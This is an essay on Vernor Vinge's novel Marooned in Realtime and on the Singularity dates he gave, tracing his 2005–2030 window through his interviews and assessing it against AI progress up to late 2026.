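# Vernor Vinge's Marooned in Realtime (1986) and the dates he gave for the Singularity

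## What happens to humanity in Marooned in Realtime, and when?

*Marooned in Realtime* is a science fiction murder mystery by the American writer Vernor Vinge. It ran as a serial in the magazine *Analog* from May to August 1986 and came out as a book that September. In the novel, the human race disappears some time in the 23rd century. The few hundred people who missed the event call it the Extinction, but they cannot agree on what it was. Some of them come to think that the name is wrong and that humanity went through what Vinge called the Singularity.

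Vinge was born in 1944 and died in March 2024. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation by technology of intelligence greater than human, after which people can no longer predict or understand events. His essay *Technological Singularity* (1993), which began as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He wrote there that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, although his novel puts the event some two centuries later.

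Vinge encountered the second half of the definition, the loss of understanding, early on as a problem in writing fiction. The blog review *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) recounts that he once sent the editor John W. Campbell a story about a human being of superhuman intelligence. Campbell sent it back with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot portray a mind beyond his own, and by the same reasoning cannot describe a society of such minds. *Marooned in Realtime* avoids this problem by keeping all its characters away from the event.

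### Bobbles and the people inside them

The bobble keeps them away. It is a perfectly spherical, mirror-like shell that a machine can create around any piece of space. Nothing outside can affect the contents, and time stops inside. Someone who enters a bobble set for a thousand years comes out a thousand years later without noticing any time pass. Kirkus Reviews (1986) explained that a one-way trip into the future takes no more than climbing inside.

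At first, nobody in *The Peace War* (1984), the novel before *Marooned in Realtime*, understands this. The people who control the first bobbles think they are permanent force fields and assume that anyone caught in one suffocates. After roughly fifty years, the early bobbles begin to burst, and the people inside walk out alive and no older. Improved machines later let the operator choose a bobble's size and duration. By the time of the sequel, people have long used bobbles as shields, weapons and storage, and for space travel, in which a ship drives itself forward with nuclear explosions.

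When humanity vanishes, the people inside bobbles are left behind. The book's detective, Wil Brierson, is a 21st-century policeman whom a criminal bobbled during a routine theft investigation. Others were fleeing a lost war or were tourists of a sort. The fan wiki Tropedia's *Across Realtime* mentions two brothers who went into stasis so that their savings could earn compound interest, and who woke to find no banks.

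Two women, Yelén and Marta Korolev, have spent fifty million years collecting such people, passing most of that time in bobbles of their own. In the opening chapter of Vinge's *Gestrandet in der Realzeit* (2018), the German edition, their town has fewer than two hundred inhabitants, and about a hundred more people are still in a bobble deep under Cambodia. Publishers Weekly's review, *Marooned in Realtime* (1988), gives the total as "some 300 people".

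The story is set so far in the future because of that last bobble. Its occupants meant to jump about fifty years ahead, but someone's mistake sent them fifty million. Continents have drifted in the meantime, and the bobble has sunk some forty kilometres down, to the edge of the magma. Yelén thinks the colony will be just large enough to survive with these hundred people, and she has put off founding it until they can join. The Korolevs ultimately want to build a civilization that can reach its own Singularity.

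Then someone tampers with the system that carries the whole colony forward in time. Marta is left outside the bobbles, keeps a diary through forty years alone on the planet, and dies ages before the others emerge. Yelén asks Brierson to find the killer. His suspects are the seven "high-techs", the travellers who left civilization last and brought the most advanced equipment. As he questions them, he also hears what each thinks became of the human race.

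### From the war of 1997 to the empty Earth

Most of the early dates come out in the opening chapter, when Yelén argues with Steve Fraley, the president of an exiled Republic of New Mexico, about whether to rescue the people under Cambodia. The history begins with a world war, which broke out in 1997. Terrible plagues followed at the beginning of the 21st century and were rumoured to have killed billions. The Peace Authority, which then ruled the world, fell in 2048. Neither disputes these events, but they disagree about the Authority's guilt. Yelén concedes only that it may have started the war and may have caused the plagues, while Fraley regards its last members as monsters.

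In *The Peace War*, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California develop the bobble. The laboratory's administrators keep it to themselves and use it to enclose the world's weapons and military bases, along with some cities and governments. They then rule as the Peace Authority. According to the review site The Alexandrian, the founders sincerely believe that the arms race will destroy mankind and that technical progress feeds it, so they use their power to stop both. They outlaw research, and most of the planet falls back to something like the 19th century. Rebels known as the Tinkers keep working on electronics in secret, and in 2048 they defeat the Authority with a better bobbler than its own.

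Vinge's future therefore diverges from real history in 1997, and a regime that forbids progress rules for the next 51 years. Knowledge still advances during this period because of the Tinkers' work, but the industry and population that might have used it are largely gone.

Recovery comes in the second half of the 21st century. In "The Ungoverned" (1985), a novella set some decades after the Authority's fall, New Mexico invades a neighbouring region where people live without a government and buy security from protection companies. Bobbles are by then an everyday technology. The next firm date is 2100, when the group under Cambodia had planned to emerge. Fraley tells Yelén that the group would have slaughtered everyone, and that she would then probably never have been born. She must therefore have been born in the 22nd century, which fits the description of her castle, where robots have hidden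 late 22nd-century machinery in the artificial ruins.

Vinge gives few dated events for the 22nd century, but he shows how technology differs between travellers who left at different times. The "low-techs" own roughly what the late 21st century could make. The high-techs, who left about a hundred years later, do not age, control their machines by thought, and each command more firepower than a whole 20th-century country. Even among the high-techs, those who left slightly later have visibly better equipment. These differences are the book's closest thing to a measurement of acceleration, and they grow towards the end. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* gives an example from the early 23rd century, when a group of mildly enhanced humans works out how to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Only two years later, another group that is a little more intelligent finds such projects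 boring.

After that the reports stop, and readers of the novel disagree about the date. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, dates the Singularity to shortly after 2210. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* says the main characters all emerge some time after 2250 and find the cities abandoned and in ruins. The Alexandrian puts the disappearance in the 22nd century.

The last of these cannot be right. One of the high-techs recalls what "we" could do by 2200, so the speaker's civilization still existed then. This comes from a speech on the Extinction that Raulerson (2013) quotes at length in the introduction to *Singularities*. The other two accounts do not really conflict, because they date different events. Broderick's 2210 is close to the date of the last news that any traveller brings from the inhabited Earth. The review's 2250 is the earliest possible date for the travellers'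 return, which leaves open how long the cities had been empty by then. Yelén's remark in the first chapter that almost all the colonists were children within one span of two hundred years also supports this reading. If the oldest grew up in the late 20th century, as some of the Authority's people must have done, the youngest grew up in the late 22nd and would have been adults by about 2210.

Humanity disappears some time after roughly 2210 and before the first travellers come back. No character sees it happen. SF Encyclopedia says the novel uses suspension to skip over the period in which, "it is implied", the human Singularity took place. Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly both give the date as "the 23rd century", which is about as exact as the text allows, so a single year such as 2210 is too precise.

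### The survivors' theories

The travellers who came back found only ambiguous clues, and fifty million years of weather have since removed most of those. Raulerson lists alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war among the high-techs' theories, and says Vinge considers and dismisses each one, largely as a matter of temperament. In Raulerson's somewhat mocking account, Vinge finds invasion too paranoid and pessimistic, considers ecological crisis nonsense, and thinks human beings are too resourceful for a nuclear exchange to wipe them out permanently.

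The novel's own history provides a better reason to doubt that war or ecological collapse explains the disappearance. The 1997 war and the plagues nearly ended the species, yet within about 150 years the survivors' descendants had far surpassed the world that the war destroyed. A disaster that left nobody at all would have to be far worse. This does not count against the invasion theory, since an invasion would be expected to make everyone disappear suddenly.

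The novel associates the case for a Singularity with the spacefarers Della Lu and Tunç Blumenthal, and the case rests on extrapolation. According to the speech that Raulerson quotes, almost every measure of progress grew exponentially over the last two thousand years of civilization, and people could see this from the 19th century on. Those who projected the curves forward got results that looked absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the 20th century and men on the moon soon after, but the results came true. By this reasoning, an absurd-looking projection is no reason to distrust the curve.

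"By 2200, we could increase human intelligence itself", the speaker recalls, and intelligence is the basis of all progress. Earlier inventions had improved people's tools but left their minds much the same. Now each improvement also made people better inventors, so the next one came sooner. The speaker guesses that by the middle of the century people could have achieved any goal that can be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, but nothing that a person of 2200 could understand. The speaker concludes that it is absurd to call that time an extinction and that the right word is Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down". The models needed to follow events past that place are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

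The dates in the speech are imprecise. Taken literally, they are 2200, 2250 and 2300, and the last two are guesses because the speaker had already left by then. They are consistent with a disappearance sometime in the 23rd century.

But even if every step of this argument is sound, it follows only that people of ordinary intelligence could not have understood the humanity of 2250 or 2300, not that they would have found the Earth empty. Beings with incomprehensible goals might have stayed and covered the planet with incomprehensible works. The survivors must also assume that minds of this kind leave, and here Raulerson can only suggest that they may have turned themselves into software and beamed it into space, or become some sort of bodiless universal mind.

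Only Lu has evidence that bears on this assumption. She has spent most of nine thousand years of her own life alone, exploring the galaxy, and has found that intelligent life is extremely rare. She also found the remains of two other civilizations, both of which had vanished much as humanity did. If advanced species regularly depart, that would explain both these remains and why the sky is so quiet. But a hostile power that destroys advanced civilizations would leave the same traces. Her discovery counts against a purely local accident, such as a war on Earth, but does little to settle whether humanity departed or was destroyed by such a power.

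In the novel, the route to superhuman intelligence is mostly intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence by linking people closely with computers. Vinge's 1993 essay allowed for several routes, including building a separate artificial mind. The novel has plenty of clever machines, but they serve as extensions of their owners. In the first chapter, Marta sits through Yelén's quarrel with her eyes closed, wearing a headband through which she directs half a dozen drones and clears stray colonists from the danger area. People like her, after a few more improvements, are supposed to have become the successors of mankind. Amplification also suits the plot because it is gradual, so a traveller can leave civilization partway through the process, with powers that astonish Brierson, and still be someone he can interview.

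Brierson finds Marta's killer, but nobody in the story proves what emptied the Earth. Many readers have still taken the Singularity explanation as settled. Kirkus Reviews used the word as the name of the disappearance, and the novelist Jo Walton, in *Murder in deep time* (2009), wrote that everyone outside the bobbles "suddenly disappeared in a Singularity". Raulerson goes further and calls it the only possible explanation left at the end, which is too strong. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* more carefully observes that Vinge seems to favour the idea but never says so outright. In a short non-fiction afterword, Vinge comments on the dates he chose.

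## Was the 23rd-century date what Vinge expected in 1986?

Vinge expected the Singularity sooner than the 23rd century, when his novel sets it. In the afterword he told his readers that, if there was no general war, they would understand the Singularity "in the only possible way", by living through it. Broderick, who quotes the line, calls it a prediction "meant as science fact". He places it on page 270. Author Wars' *Afterword (Marooned in Realtime)*, an entry in an online bibliography, gives the length of the Bluejay Books hardcover as 270 pages, so the prediction would be on the last page of that edition.

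When the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed Vinge's 1993 essay, the guest editor who introduced it traced the haunting idea of a singularity in "humanity's near future" back to *Marooned in Realtime*. The story sets the Singularity in the 23rd century, so the editor was presumably thinking of the nearer date in the afterword.

Broderick also quotes Vinge apologising for the speed of events in the novel. Vinge said he had shown artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification advancing at what he suspected was "a snail's pace". He explained, "I needed civilization to last long enough to hang a plot on it." Broderick's excerpts give no source for this remark. It may well come from the afterword, but it could also come from a later talk or letter. If it dates from 1986, it is direct evidence of what Vinge thought when the book came out, but if it dates from the late 1990s, it might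 be hindsight, since he had by then published much earlier dates. The prediction on page 270 does not have this problem, and it is enough by itself to rule out the 23rd century as his expectation.

The afterword gives no year for its prediction, but a rough one can be estimated from the ages of its readers. Someone who was 20 in 1986 turns 80 in 2046, and someone who was 35 turns 80 in 2031. Vinge was addressing both, so his words imply a date before about the middle of the 21st century, perhaps well before. Longer lifespans would allow a later date, but hardly by a century and a half.

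### Why a novelist would delay the Singularity

Vinge had explained the difficulty in an opinion column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, sixteen months before *The Peace War* began to appear in *Analog*. The column was only 711 words long, according to his *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993). In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

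The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the main passage. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, and he expected the world to then pass far beyond human understanding. He believed this prospect already troubled a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, "one needs a nuclear war in between".

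A writer of realistic science fiction extends present technology. If that leads to minds greater than human within a few decades, Campbell's objection applies to everything after that point. Interstellar empires would take much longer to build, so they fall in the part of the future that nobody can describe. The writer must either set the story before the change or invent something to hold it back.

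Twenty years later Vinge still described the problem in much the same way. In a 2003 interview for the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, Blaschke asked him how the idea had affected his fiction. Vinge answered that he liked both hard science fiction and stories with a grand sweep, such as Olaf Stapledon's, and that the two conflicted. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to him to belong after the human era, and neither he nor his audience was post-human. He called this a powerful constraint, but one with "some obvious work-arounds", and the first he named was "an incredibly big disaster that sends us to a lower technological level". The disaster should not destroy everything, since it attracts a writer by leaving mixtures of old and new technology that can still be described.

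*The Peace War* fits this description, and the Peace Authority's ban on research prolongs the effect of the novel's disaster. In the sequel, once the Singularity can no longer be put off, the bobbles carry the characters past it. This is why Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* describes the two novels as splitting the world in time, while Vinge's later books split it in space.

Those later books, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), use the other work-around Vinge mentioned to Blaschke. Their galaxy has Zones, regions that differ in how far technology can advance. In the Slow Zone, where humanity began, all technical progress levels off after a few hundred years. Vinge had found a more modest solution at the start of his career. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, his sister talked him out of a first story about a human with a computer-enhanced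 mind and into one about a similarly enhanced chimpanzee. That story became "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), and its chimpanzee did not have to be cleverer than Vinge.

By 2005 the disaster that delays the Singularity was a familiar enough device to annoy some readers. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to an internet discussion group, Sullivan (2005) reminded readers that the disappearance in *Marooned in Realtime* was a "plot device". Justin Fang replied that he was tired of stories in which the Singularity is inevitable and imminent "unless disaster and/or deliberate suppression interferes", both of which occur in the future history of the bobble novels.

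The war is easier to read as a forecast than the Zones are, because Vinge thought a war could really happen. In about 1998, replying to commentaries on his ideas that the economist Robin Hanson had collected, he called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario". One could therefore read the novel as his forecast for a world that has its general war, and the afterword as his forecast for a world that does not. The "snail's pace" remark counts against this reading. It concerns the speed of research on intelligence rather than the war, and it implies that Vinge would have expected faster progress than the book shows, even after a war.

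In his reply to the commentaries, Vinge also recalled having claimed somewhere that a post-Singularity world could reach any goal that humans can state and objectively measure. He added that perhaps he had only put the claim "in the mouth of a character (which is always safer)". One of the high-techs says something very similar in the speech that gives the dates 2200 and 2250. Vinge went on to accept in his reply that his critic Michael Nielsen had found clear goals that could not be attained. If he held the speech's main claim this loosely, its dates are poor evidence of what he believed.

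### Where the 180 years come from

Vinge's date for the Singularity appears to move 180 years earlier, from 2210, roughly the earliest date for the disappearance in the novel, to 2030, the latest date that would not have surprised him in 1993. Two plot decisions account for the difference.

The war and the Peace Authority take up the 51 years from 1997 to 2048, which only approximates the time lost. The Tinkers made some progress during those years, but some of the decades after 2048 must have gone into rebuilding, so the total loss could be well above 51 years.

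The remaining 129 years come from slow progress. Excluding the Authority's reign, the novel still has 162 years of free technical development between 1997 and 2210. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, which is only 33 years after 1997. The novel's civilization needs about five times as long. Measured against 2046, when the 20-year-old reader of the afterword turns 80, it needs a little over three times as long. A disappearance later in the 23rd century, which the text permits, would raise both ratios.

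| Part of the gap between 2030 and 2210 | Years | Reason in the novels |
|---|---|---|
| War, plagues and the ban on research, 1997–2048 | 51 | The disaster that keeps the future describable |
| Slow progress in the remaining years | 129 | Time for the plot |
| Total | 180 | |

The plot explains most of the slowness too. *The Peace War* had set the Authority's fall in 2048, so a sequel could not have its Singularity much before then. "The Ungoverned" had added some decades of recognisably human life after that date. *Marooned in Realtime* also needs a century between its low-techs and its high-techs, which moves the date from the late 21st century to the late 22nd. A few final years of runaway progress bring it to about 2210. Vinge could have reached that date without making a forecast.

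### Did his expectation shorten by a smaller amount?

The 23rd-century date may have been what Vinge expected in 1986. No pre-1993 forecast in which he names a year has turned up, and the bibliography he drew up in May 1993 lists no non-fiction on the subject between the *Omni* column and the essay. An earlier figure might still be found in his story collections of 1987 and 1988, which both contain "original commentary" according to the bibliography, or in two interviews from 1992. Author Wars' *Vernor Vinge (Part 2 of 3)* records a long interview with Elton Elliott in *Science Fiction Review* that year. In May 1992 Vinge also talked about singularities and the future on a Californian radio station, and the conversation is now online as KPFA's *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024), Science Fiction Master, 1992* (2025).

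Unless one of these settles the matter, we have to infer what Vinge expected in the 1980s from loose phrases. "Soon" could mean ten years or fifty. "More than a century hence" is looser still, since it implies only that by about 2083 an intelligible future would require a war. Vinge could have written both the column and the afterword while privately expecting the Singularity in 2045, in which case the window he gave in 1993 would have been a real change of mind. But the change would have been far smaller than 180 years. If we take the column's century as an estimate, which is generous, his forecast moved 53 years earlier, from 2083 to 2030. The afterword allows a shift of about 16 years, from 2046 to 2030.

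The condition about war complicates the comparison. In 1986 Vinge promised his readers the Singularity only if there was no general war. His 1993 sentence, as reproduced in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, has no such condition: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The Cold War had ended in between, but his later statements suggest that he still worried about war. In the reply of about 1998 he feared that the 1990s would turn out to be "a short, blissfully ignorant period", and *A Finite Future* (2011), an article on his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, quotes him qualifying his forecast with "barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war".

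He may have changed his mind about how much a war would delay the Singularity. In the same reply he discussed the use of weapons of mass destruction by small groups, and thought confrontations between superstates "still very plausible". He then agreed with another commentator, Anders Sandberg, that such destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. This is hard to reconcile with a plot in which war and its aftermath set civilization back half a century, unless he meant something much smaller than the catastrophe of 1997. If he had come to believe it of large wars as well, he would have forecast an earlier date for a world at war without changing his forecast for a world at peace.

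The most direct statement against any change comes from the 2003 interview, in which Blaschke asked Vinge whether his conception of the singularity had changed since he first began thinking about it. Vinge said that his opinions had not changed "in any substantial way", though he had shifted his weighting of the possibilities, such as which technologies would bring it about. This is weaker evidence about the date than it appears, because Blaschke asked about the concept, and Vinge could have kept the concept while moving its arrival by twenty years. He was also looking back over two decades, and people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Still, the one change he mentioned was not to the date. Broderick, writing two years before the interview, had also concluded that Vinge had not changed his mind since 1986.

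An interview from 1995 is more useful, because it shows how loosely Vinge could speak about dates even after he had published a range of them. Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, offered him an imaginary return ticket to any point in the past or future, and Vinge chose fifty years ahead. If his ideas were right, he said, the Singularity would happen "within 50 years", and if they were wrong, fifty years would probably be long enough to show why. That puts the limit at 2045, a year before the date the afterword implies for a 20-year-old reader. He had picked a round number large enough to be safe, so it would be odd to conclude that his forecast had slipped by fifteen years since 1993. A promise to readers that they would live to see the Singularity may also have been chosen to be safe.

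## Where did the window of 2005–2030 come from, and did Vinge keep to it?

The window comes from Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and rests mainly on the growth of computer hardware. Vinge described four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The links between people and machines might become so close that the people count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

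Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence. If programmers never managed to write an artificial mind, people working closely with computers might still reach superhuman intelligence. He thought intelligence amplification was very likely the easier route, since it starts from minds that already work. But he pointed out that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and in notes he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that the biological route does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would therefore be delayed.

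Vinge concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, largely because hardware had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Such a forecast never expires if people keep repeating it with the same number, so Vinge avoided "a relative-time ambiguity" by naming 2005 and 2030. He also quoted the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Good's deadline was seven years away when Vinge wrote.

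The 2005–2030 window is looser than the thirty-year claim, which would run out in 2023. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, which points to about 2013. He probably did not calculate either figure carefully, but both dates fall inside the window, so 2030 looks like the latest year he expected rather than his best guess.

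Vinge's dates were for greater-than-human intelligence, so a machine that merely equals a person would not fulfil his prediction, although he had little doubt that a superior one would follow shortly. He expected the human era to end soon afterwards but gave no separate date for that. Later he allowed that the change might be slow. In his 2003 notes he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) added that people might argue about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. If one were under way in 2030, they could also argue about whether he had been right.

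Vinge attached no probability to the word "surprised". One reader may take it to mean a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside the window, and another a one-in-fifty chance. It is also unclear whether he would have been surprised if the event never came. Later in the same essay he wrote, "Well, maybe it won't happen at all", and considered how that might come about.

### How far computers were from the brain in 1992

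Whether thirty years was long enough depended on how much computing a brain does. In August 1992 the American supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. By Vinge's account, the participants generally agreed that a mind need not be biological, but they argued at length about hardware. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw processing power.

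Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believe. In a 2006 interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge recalled a researcher at the workshop who thought that computation might happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside the cell. Vinge wrote in the essay that if neurons are that powerful, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion.

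An illustrative calculation, not Vinge's own, turns these gaps into dates. Suppose that computing power doubles every 18 months from 1992. Closing a gap of a factor of a thousand takes about 10 doublings, or 15 years, so parity comes in about 2007. Closing a gap of a factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, so parity comes in about 2042. The larger gap is ten million times the smaller one but takes only a little over three times as long to close. If computing power doubles every two years instead, the dates become 2012 and 2058.

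Moravec's ten to forty years, counted from 1992, run from 2002 to 2032. That is close enough to 2005–2030 that Vinge may well have had it in mind when he chose his years, although he did not say so. But parity is only one condition for the Singularity. Vinge expected devising the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so he concluded that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If parity came only in 2032, an artificial mind could hardly arrive by 2030. His upper limit makes sense if he expected parity well before then, or if he was counting on intelligence amplification, which can use the existing human brain.

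Vinge seems to have considered early parity between machines and human minds at least plausible. Broderick describes a talk that Vinge gave in San Diego in February 1995, and connects the window of 2005 to 2030 with the optimists' view that machines only a hundred or a thousand times better than existing ones could mimic a human mind. If hardware doubles in power every 18 months, a hundredfold improvement from 1995 takes ten years, which gives 2005. A thousandfold improvement gives 2010, which leaves twenty years to develop the software by 2030. In the same talk, Vinge insisted that the trends in computing at the time would continue for another three decades.

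In the essay he had been less sure of this. If the gap was a factor of ten billion, he thought the Singularity might never come, whereas the calculation above would suggest a delay of only a few decades. Better chips are harder to design, and if engineers could not automate the design work, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful computers that they could not improve further, and nothing would "wake up".

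Vinge returned to this question in July 2010, in a talk at a conference on applications of AI. By then, supercomputers had reached petaflop speeds, or a million billion calculations per second. In his notes for the talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that hardware still seemed on track with the projection in Moravec's later book *Robot* (1999).

### The date in his later statements

After 1993 Vinge repeated the window many times, usually when asked. The designer Natasha Vita-More asked him in a 1997 interview whether he had changed his mind about the timing. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes his reply: his estimates had not changed, and he would be surprised if the Singularity happened "before 2004 or after 2030". He added that he did not consider it certain. The 2004 is probably a slip, since he gave 2005 again later. The fifty years he had mentioned to Kelly in 1995 had therefore not replaced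 the window.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that he still thought the range "reasonable". When *Reason* asked three years later whether we were still on track, he said he thought so. By then 2005 had passed, and he joked that he would stand by that half of the forecast. McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, asked again at "roughly the half-way point", and Vinge answered "on track". His friends had the same question, and in 2010 he told his audience that he was keeping to his 1993 schedule.

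After 2005 had passed, Vinge often gave only the upper limit, 2030. *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (Boing Boing, April 2009) quoted him doing so. In August 2011 he told Ottinger (*A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, 2011) that, barring catastrophes, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. His reason was that computation and communication "seem to be going like gangbusters".

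Some journalists and writers attributed later dates to Vinge. Hafner (2001), in *A Scientist's Art*, a profile for *The New York Times*, wrote that he saw the Singularity as "most likely arriving between 2020 and 2040". Broderick (2001), in *RE*, a mailing-list post, quoted a passage from his own book in which, "for Vinge", trends in computing form a wall across the future "somewhere between 2030 and 2100". *AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020*, a 2007 interview in IT World Canada, gives his expected date as "anytime after 2020".

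None of these ranges is in Vinge's own words. In the passage that Broderick posted, Vinge speaks only of "the near historical future", and elsewhere in the book Broderick says Vinge expected the event by perhaps 2025 or 2030, so it is hard to attribute a range that starts in 2030 to him. In the 2007 interview he says "the next few decades". Hafner's range is harder to dismiss, because she talked with him over lunch and he may well have mentioned 2040. If he doubted 2030 in 2001, he no longer did when he wrote his notes two years later.

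### Software, war and the conditions on the forecast

Vinge worried more about software as time went on. In his 1993 essay he treated it mainly as a cause of delay. By 1999, when Salon interviewed him for *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, he was convinced that software complexity was the main obstacle to intelligent computers. In his 2003 notes he wrote that one passage of the essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity: people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise the parts into a superhuman mind.

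He summed up this possibility in a half-serious rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every 18 months to two years. According to the counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. A millionfold gain in hardware would add only twice as much to the software as a thousandfold gain. Even if hardware kept improving exponentially, software would improve by only a fixed amount in each period.

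This worry did not push Vinge's forecast back, and a talk he gave in February 2007 helps to explain why. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined a scenario in which large software projects fail in more and more spectacular ways. Customers stop asking for faster hardware because nobody can make proper use of it. Manufacturers slow their improvements, and research on new materials eventually stagnates. Moore's law fails, even though there may be no physical barrier in sight. Bad software ends the hardware growth on which the Singularity depends, so there is no Singularity at all in the foreseeable future.

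The talk has a comic scene set in 2040, in which elderly nerds wander around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. The year was part of the scenario, not a new date for the Singularity. In a note added for people who might read the talk out of context, Vinge still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

His scenario leaves out the possibility that software is hard enough to take until 2045, say, but not so hard that the computer industry gives up on better chips. Vinge came closer to allowing for a simple delay when he told Reason that the highest estimates of what neurons can do might push parity "significantly further into the future", but he considered this less likely than a failure of software.

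He put physical disaster ahead of both, and nuclear war between states first among the disasters. In 2009 he told McCauley that he would amend his timeline to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. In an interview with Marshall, given after his novel *The Children of the Sky* came out in October 2011, he said he should have made that point in the 1993 paper.

His view of the most likely route also changed, though he kept the same dates throughout. In 2006 he found the combination of people, networks and databases the most intriguing trend, and in 2009 he said that pure AI "has been in eclipse". By 2010 he had added a route not on his original list, "Digital Gaia", in which the small networked processors inside everyday objects together become a superhuman being.

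After 2011 he seldom spoke about timing in print. In a July 2012 interview, Education Futures' *The Singularity and Schools*, he said he was "still where I was in my 1993 essay", but he was explaining his definition, and the words "by 2030" in that article are the interviewer's. His latest known statement that names a year is from April 2018, when he said in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030, "if such a development is possible". He thought only a catastrophe that ended civilization could prevent or postpone it. He discussed the Singularity again in 2019 on a podcast by Pesce, whose description of the episode gives no date for it.

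Vinge did not change the date in any known statement of his own. The upper limit of 2030 was 37 years away when he first gave it and 12 years away in 2018. This answers Platt well, since a forecaster who kept saying "thirty years" would have reached 2048 by then. It is weaker evidence that Vinge kept reconsidering the question, because interviewers were asking him about a famous sentence, and apart from the remark about Moravec's projection in 2010, he mostly repeated it without a fresh calculation. The 2018 version is also safer than the original. If 2030 passes without a Singularity, defenders of the later version can say that superhuman intelligence was never possible and that Vinge's timing wasn't at fault.

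## How does the 2005–2030 window stand in December 2026?

The 2005–2030 window has just over four years left as of early December 2026. Vinge was right about the lower limit, since nobody created a greater-than-human intelligence before 2005. This was a modest success, given that Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

The thirty-year version of the forecast failed. Vinge presented his essay at the end of March 1993 and believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years". Those years ended in March 2023 without it, and one online archive of failed AI predictions lists the forecast as closed and incorrect for that reason. In the essay's abstract, Vinge was a little more cautious, predicting only "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. A defender could therefore argue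 that the means existed in 2023 and that nobody had finished using them. That argument depends on whether "means" includes knowing how to build such an intelligence, and it doesn't apply to the sentence in the main text, which is about creation.

The window is the better test, because Vinge gave it to make the thirty-year claim more exact and kept repeating it until 2018. Scoring him on 2030 gives him more than seven extra years, though, and anyone who takes thirty years as his best guess can fairly say he was at least three and a half years too early.

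### What counts as greater than human

Whether the event has already happened depends on whether a machine only has to outdo the best people at particular kinds of intellectual work, or must outdo them at all intellectual work and drive its own further improvement.

The narrow standard cannot be quite what Vinge had in mind. He pointed out in 1993 that chess programs could already beat almost all humans, and he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If such things counted, the Singularity would have happened before he forecast it. He also quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must surpass people in "all the intellectual activities", and he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity.

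But Vinge never said that the new intelligence had to outperform humans at everything. He expected progress to become much faster once such an intelligence was driving it. A machine that took over research and sped it up enormously would probably have satisfied him, even if it had some odd weaknesses.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

AI met the narrow standard in mathematics in 2026. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the AI company OpenAI released 372 results at once on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann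 Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge obtained it, along with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean, from models made by Anthropic, another AI company.

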